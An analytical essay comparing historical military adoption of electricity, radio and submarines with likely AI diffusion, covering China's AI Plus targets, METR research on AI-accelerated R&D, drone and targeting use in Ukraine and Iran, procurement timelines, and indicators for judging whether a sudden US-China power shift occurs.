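*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity and calls both general-purpose technologies, meaning they keep improving, have many uses, and depend on other inventions and on changes in how people work. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899. They supplied 55% in 1919, and the full effect on productivity came in the 1920s.

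Armed forces took about as long to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphy by 1900. Navies first used it in war in 1904, and by 1914 Britain had a patchy worldwide network. Aircraft carried radios at the end of the First World War, but the radios worked badly. Germany did not give its air force a complete set of radio equipment until 1938, fifty years after Hertz's demonstration.

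The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, and people caused much of the delay. Senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority at sea, because a captain with a radio could receive orders from land. The Navy also kept losing its best electricians to civilian employers.

Ding and Dafoe argue that such a technology favours countries with strong civilian industry. In 1904 Russian forces jammed Japanese radio signals, one of the first uses of electronic warfare. But Russia had too little electrical industry to keep up with Britain, and its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

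Submarines spread much faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. A submarine had few uses, so a navy could adopt it without waiting for the rest of the economy to change.

Ding applied the same reasoning to whole economies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises his argument that although Japan led in chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, the United States gained more from computers because it had more software engineers and used computers in more kinds of work. Ding also thinks China is worse at spreading technology through its economy than most people assume, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. If he is right, a Chinese breakthrough in AI would not by itself make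 China stronger than the United States.

Electricity may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because an army can download a new model in an afternoon, whereas a factory had to install wires and motors. Even well-informed people misjudged electricity's military uses. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented many electrical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Others expected electric death rays. Today's forecasts may likewise focus on the wrong military uses of AI.

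### Money, organisation and know-how

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the speed at which militaries adopt an innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much the organisation has to change. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both. Britain completed the first one with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but navies run by battleship officers had to reorganise around pilots. Japan showed what a fleet of carriers could do only in 1941, at Pearl Harbor, and few countries have ever built carriers. When an innovation is cheap but requires a lot of reorganisation, Horowitz expects young organisations to adopt it sooner than old ones.

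By this measure, a translation program should spread quickly, since it costs little and leaves the translators in place. A system that recommends targets to a general would spread more slowly because it changes who makes decisions. The PLA's divided command would make that change harder.

In a 2018 article that Ding and Dafoe quote, Horowitz suggested that AI might narrow the gap between strong and weak armies if civilian companies continued to lead its development. He added that it might not if the most important uses came from secret military research, or if computing were too expensive for most countries. Ding and Dafoe think he makes adoption sound too easy, and point out that an army has not electrified just because it has bought one dynamo.

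*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. Its main historical comparison is with the years before the First World War. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship more powerful than any other, in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships in service by 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, but China did not field its own stealth fighter, the J-20, until about 2017, and the J-20 at first flew with Russian engines.

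Small faults are one reason advanced weapons are hard to build. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli give the example of a jet engine with a 0.1% chance of failing, which is too high for a fighter with only one engine. If that were the risk on each flight, an air force that flew 100 such fighters 200 times each a year would have about 20 engine failures. The Gillis explain in War on the Rocks that engineers learn to remove faults like these through long practice, and that much of what they know is not in any document a spy could steal.

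The Gillis' evidence is from 2018, and China has since put its own engines in the J-20 and built the jet in large numbers. Copying AI is much easier than copying an engine, since developers can download open models or train their own on a stronger model's answers. Their argument applies better to the drones, sensors and missiles that carry the models. Even there, China could build something cheaper to defeat an American weapon instead of copying it.

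### AI Plus as a test

China's AI Plus (AI+) policy of August 2025 sets dated targets that can be used to test the view that AI will spread slowly. It aims for an "adoption rate" of AI devices and agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, in the translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. American factories took twenty years to raise the share of their power that came from electric motors from 5% to 55%. Reaching 70% in little more than two years would be far faster if the two figures measured the same thing.

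It is unclear what the target in China's AI diffusion plan measures. One newsletter interprets it as the share of people in China who use AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment asked several people, including Chinese people with backgrounds in law or policy, whether it covers the whole economy or only the plan's six priority areas, and got different answers. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, he concludes that nobody could measure the adoption rate even if the wording were clear, and that officials use such targets mainly as a signal.

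The definition matters a lot. Suppose a town has 100 companies with 50 employees each, and five people at each of 80 companies use a chatbot for one hour of an eight-hour day.

| What officials count | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| Companies where anyone uses AI | 80% |
| Employees who use AI | 8% |
| Working hours spent using AI | 1% |

The town has passed the 2027 target by the first measure but has made little progress towards it by the third. Ding's argument depends on something closer to the third measure, because productivity rises when companies reorganise their work.

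Sheehan doubts that the policy will speed up adoption much. Earlier Chinese technology campaigns worked because local governments had money to spend and private investors followed them. But investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and local governments have lost much of their income from land sales. AI is also harder to adopt than the delivery apps and mobile payments of the 2010s, which a restaurant could start using without changing how it cooked. Sheehan expects policies like this to have most of their effect within about two years, in this case by the summer of 2027.

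He does not share Ding's low opinion of China's record and thinks the country has spread new technology very successfully for twenty years. Richer cities could still lead the way, and the policy gives officials some protection if their experiments fail. Specialists in the DigiChina forum offer evidence for both men. Angela Zhang, a law professor, notes that robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones. Ben Murphy, a translator at CSET, says that state universities and institutes have long made a larger share of discoveries in China than in the United States, and that Chinese companies have struggled to use them.

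A reported adoption rate above 70% in 2027 would therefore be little evidence for or against either view. If the industries that use AI most also became more productive by 2028, AI would be spreading much faster than electricity did. The slow view predicts that adoption figures will rise by then without a rise in productivity.

### The case for a sudden lead

People who expect a sudden shift think AI systems will take over much of the work of AI research. They expect the better AI that results to speed up research again, so a company that was slightly ahead pulls away from its rivals and its government can turn the lead into military power before anyone catches up.

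Evidence for the early steps grew in November 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures them by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows roughly tenfold in a year. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At the same pace they would reach 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

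METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress was about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

That was faster than even some people known for early forecasts had expected. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz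 (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot properly check the study of Anthropic because the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR was very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

The 3.6-month doubling time is easier to examine, and critics have found more problems with the horizons than with the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the same were true of the new tasks, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere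 from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, though, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in little more than four months, so the error would hardly change a forecast.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. So even when the length of tasks models can complete doubles at a steady rate, the improvement needed for each doubling can change a lot.

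A more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. The extrapolation put the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam's figures for real work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap would be smaller if some of the companies' tasks were impossible for anyone or if Anthropic's models were far ahead, and Naam discusses both objections. But even a gap a tenth as large would matter for a forecast of automated research.

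Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that measured acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models on such work millions of times because a computer can check the answers.

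### How a three-month lead could grow

Suppose an American company is three months ahead of a Chinese one when AI doubles the American company's pace, so that it makes two months of progress, at the old rate, every month. If the Chinese company stays at the old rate, it will be 15 months behind after a year. If instead its own models become good enough to double its pace three months after the American company's did, it will be six months behind at the old rate after a year, a gap it can cover in three months at the new rate.

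A fast shift would require something to keep the follower from speeding up too. A chip shortage could do that, because automated researchers need computers to run on and to carry out their experiments. Ending sales of the leader's best models could also help, because rivals could no longer learn from their answers. China is short of chips, so that part of the argument is plausible, but Chinese open models have so far stayed within a few months of the best publicly available American ones.

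### From test scores to military effect

METR found AI models weaker at the kind of work that makes up most of war. A programmer can run a program in seconds to see whether it works, but a commander can't test a plan a thousand times against the real enemy. Testing it in a simulation teaches him what works in the simulation, which may not work against the enemy.

Much of AI's effect on the balance of power also depends on physical equipment. Better AI could design a missile in a week, but workers would still have to build the factory, test the missile and train the crews. If design took one year of a six-year project and AI eliminated that year, the project would still take five years.

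Cyber operations are the main exception. An AI agent can often tell at once whether it has broken into a computer, and it doesn't need a new factory to do so. If a short lead in AI ever decided a contest between great powers, the decisive advantage would most likely appear first in cyber operations. But a defender with slightly older models could still repair many weaknesses before an attack, disconnect important systems, or threaten to retaliate with ordinary weapons.

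### Evidence from Ukraine and Iran

In Ukraine, the need to survive drove the development of military AI more than any AI budget did. Russian jamming cut the radio links between pilots and their drones, so small companies built modules that lock on to a target and steer the drone through the last part of its flight. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. But Ukraine bought only about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, less than 1% of the total.

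Ukraine was also spending about a third of its national income on its armed forces, and its allies paid for many of the weapons. The war let engineers hear from soldiers within days what had failed, which money alone could not buy in peacetime. Russia learned in the same way and answered with its own guided drones and with drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. AI helped both armies without giving either a decisive advantage.

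When the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, it used AI it had developed in peacetime. American forces said they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, beginning on 28 February. Their commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his staff used AI tools to sort large amounts of data and that people made the final decisions. American newspapers identified one of the tools as Palantir's Maven Smart System, which used Anthropic's Claude.

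The Pentagon started Maven in 2017. Seven years later, in early 2024, American officers spoke publicly for the first time about using it to find targets for air strikes. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion over several years, far less than the $54.6 billion it later requested for one drone office. The project had mainly required time for staff to connect the software to military data and learn to use it.

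In the war, American forces also used LUCAS, an attack drone based on Iran's own Shahed. It reached combat about seven months after the Pentagon first showed it publicly in July 2025. The drones cost roughly $35,000 each, so they did not need a large budget either. They were quick to field because engineers began with a design that Iran and Russia had already tested in war.

It is unclear how much AI contributed to the results. The United States had far better aircraft than Iran and had watched many targets for years, so it would have hit many of them without AI. Finding targets faster did not quickly give Washington what it wanted. Iran continued to launch missiles and drones for weeks and nearly stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. A war between the United States and China would be a harder test, because each could attack the other's satellites, networks and data centres.

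### A timeline for money approved in 2026

The time it takes to turn money into a trained unit depends mostly on what the money buys. The table follows two invented projects approved in March 2026.

| Stage | Office software on existing computers | Drones that need a model from a new data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Money approved | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Data centre | Already running | Work begins September 2026; running May 2028 |
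| Model | Already available to download | Trained by November 2028 |
| Procurement | Contract June 2026; delivery December 2026 | Drones ordered, tested and delivered by November 2030 |
| Trained unit | June 2027 | November 2031 |

Some of these intervals come from real cases: the time it took to build Huawei's first data centre at Horinger, the six months or less that PLA suppliers often had, and Replicator's two-year deadline, which the Pentagon missed. The rest are guesses, including six months to train the model and a year to train the unit with the drones.

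The drone project could finish sooner if its managers bought the drones and trained crews with an older AI model while builders worked on the data centre, then installed the new model as an update. The unit might then be ready in 2029. But such overlaps can fail, as they did for DARPA's self-driving vehicle in the 1980s.

Slow contracting or a shortage of chips could also delay the project. Much of the money China's planners expect for 2026 to 2030 will not be spent until late in that period, so any military effects would mostly appear in the 2030s.

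This timeline is a problem for people who use the fast view to justify large new programmes. If automated researchers decide the contest in 2027, a data centre that opens in May 2028 will be too late. Only computers already running or nearly finished could affect the result.

### Signs to watch in 2027, 2028 and 2030

No single sign would settle whether the balance had shifted. The table gives nine that outsiders could at least partly observe.

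| By the end of | Sign | What it would suggest | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | China reports more than 70% AI adoption | Many people or companies have tried AI | Officials choose the definition |
| 2027 | Outside testers find AI speeding up research at several companies | The early steps of the fast view are right | Gains in programming may not extend to other work |
| 2027 | The Pentagon signs drone contracts for several years | Suppliers can afford to build factories | Drones may arrive without working software |
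| 2028 | A Chinese company trains a leading model only on Chinese chips | American export controls matter less | It may have used foreign chips secretly |
| 2028 | PLA units repeatedly order the same AI system | The system has passed its trials | The PLA may hide its most important orders |
| 2028 | Troops use AI in exercises despite jamming and an opponent who can improvise | Units can use it under pressure | Armies publicise successes and hide failures |
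| 2030 | China reaches 9,800 EFLOPS | It has much more civilian computing power | The total does not reveal military use |
| 2030 | Industries that use AI most become much more productive | AI is strengthening the economy behind the army | Growth can have other causes |
| 2030 | Armed forces have large, permanent corps of AI technicians | They have reorganised around the technology | They may have renamed existing jobs |

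The easiest signs to see, such as China's total computing capacity, are mostly the weakest evidence of military strength. Military exercises are better evidence, but foreigners see only what the army shows them or what intelligence agencies discover.

The last sign, a dedicated AI corps, has precedents. Fiske proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, and American forces formed one eight years later, during the war with Spain. In 1942 Britain created a corps to maintain its army's electrical and mechanical equipment, and by May 1945 it had 158,000 people. A comparable AI corps would be hard to hide because the armed forces would have to recruit, train and promote its members for years.

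Nearly all the equipment the PLA could use in 2027 will have come from earlier budgets. Observers could therefore be misled if the Pentagon's warning about Taiwan and 2027 leads them to connect any AI news from that year with an invasion.

By the end of 2028 the two views should be easier to tell apart. If METR's trend continues, models will by then complete software tasks that take a person more than a year. If armies still use AI mainly for paperwork, sorting data and steering a few drones, the fast view will have been wrong about war, even if it was right about research. If one country's cyber forces can regularly break into networks that its rival has strong reasons to protect, and the rival can't do the same, the slow view will be hard to defend.

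### Reacting too early or too late

A government that responds to a rival's AI plan too early may waste money and provoke the rival, but if it waits for proof, it may not have enough time left to respond. On the drone timeline above, a country that started from nothing when it saw the trained unit in November 2031 would not have its own until July 2037.

Whether a country should respond to a rival's plan depends on how likely the plan is to work and how much each mistake would lose the country. Suppose a full response costs 10 and prevents the loss of 90 that the plan's success would cause. Responding is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10/90, or 11%. If the response also provokes the rival into new spending that costs the first country another 20, the total cost is 30 and the threshold rises to 33%. A government that ignores the rival's reaction will therefore respond to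 too many plans.

If the chance of success is 20%, the full response still costs 30, while doing nothing has an expected cost of 18 (a fifth of 90). A limited response can be better than both. If it costs 5, provokes nobody and halves the possible loss to 45, its expected cost is 14 (5 plus a fifth of 45). Governments could, for example, repair weak computer networks, spread important equipment over more sites, or pay for a factory design without building the factory. Most of these steps would be useful even if the rival's plan failed, and they don't threaten anyone.

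The numbers are invented, and real governments rarely agree on such figures. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 would put the possible loss far above 90 and might think a limited response is reckless. But spending more would not help much if the money buys buildings that open in 2028. In that case, the useful measures are those that work within months, such as protecting existing models from theft, reserving computers for defence, and agreeing with the rival on how to handle a dangerous accident.
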